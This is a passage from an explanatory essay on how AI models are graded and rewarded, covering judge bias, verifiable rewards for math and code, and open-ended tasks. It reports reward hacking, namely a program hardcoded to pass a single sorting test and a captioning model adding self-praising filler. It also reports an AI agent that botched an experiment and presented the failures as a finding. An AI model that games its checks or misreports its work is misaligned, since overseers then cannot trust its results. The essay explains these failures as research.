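*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models' bias towards their own output. Greater ability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### When a program can check the answer

Mathematics and code need fewer human labels because a correct answer is often much easier to check than to find. In the earlier problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, a program can check an answer without a human judge or an answer key by substituting it into x/(3x − 7). The correct answer, x = 14, gives 14/35, which is 2/5, while the wrong answer, x = 7, gives 7/14, or 1/2.

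For most mathematics problems, a person or a textbook supplies the final answer, and a program compares the model's answer with it. For code, a program runs tests. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people only have to make sure that the proof establishes the intended statement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem many times and receives a reward of 1 when the check passes and 0 when it fails. Training can then make successful attempts more likely, using the same algorithms that train a model on a reward model's scores.

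Automatic checks save money because they can be reused. The $200 coding task from Mechanize's example, which a model attempts 64 times in each of five training runs, produces 320 results at about 63 cents each. Paying an expert $45 an hour to spend ten minutes marking each attempt would cost $2,400. The checking program also applies the same standard to every attempt and has no bias towards its own style.

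People still have to write the problems and the tests, and a faulty test does more damage than a single wrong label because it affects every attempt at the problem. Suppose the only test of a sorting program gives it the numbers 3, 1, 2. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes. If the model writes such a program even once, it gets the full reward, and training makes the model more likely to write it again. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that even carefully reviewed tests can also reject correct code.

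Tests also don't measure some qualities, such as whether other programmers can understand the code. Developers can have a judge model grade these qualities using a rubric, but that reintroduces the model's biases.

### Tasks without a reliable check

A program cannot fully verify the answers to most questions that people ask a chatbot. For the tenant's question, it could check the deadline against the law, but not whether the suggested letter will persuade the landlord. The landlord's decision will only be known weeks later, and even if the landlord agrees, the letter may not be the reason.

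Developers can sometimes turn part of an open-ended task into a task with a checkable answer. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier captioning method, CapRL, in which a strong model writes multiple-choice questions about a picture. Another model answers them using only the caption, and the share of correct answers becomes the reward. Errors that no question covers don't lower the reward. A CapRL model also learned to add that its description gave "sufficient information to answer any related questions about the image". RubiCap's captions beat those of a CapRL model of the same size in about 60% of comparisons.

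Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show limits to these substitutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers produced none that the staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result matters for AI labels because a judge model has to score arguments when there is no answer to check.

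The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 round in which models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the tested models' output length capped too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced results would have passed this experiment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

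Human checking can also show when human checks are no longer needed. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.
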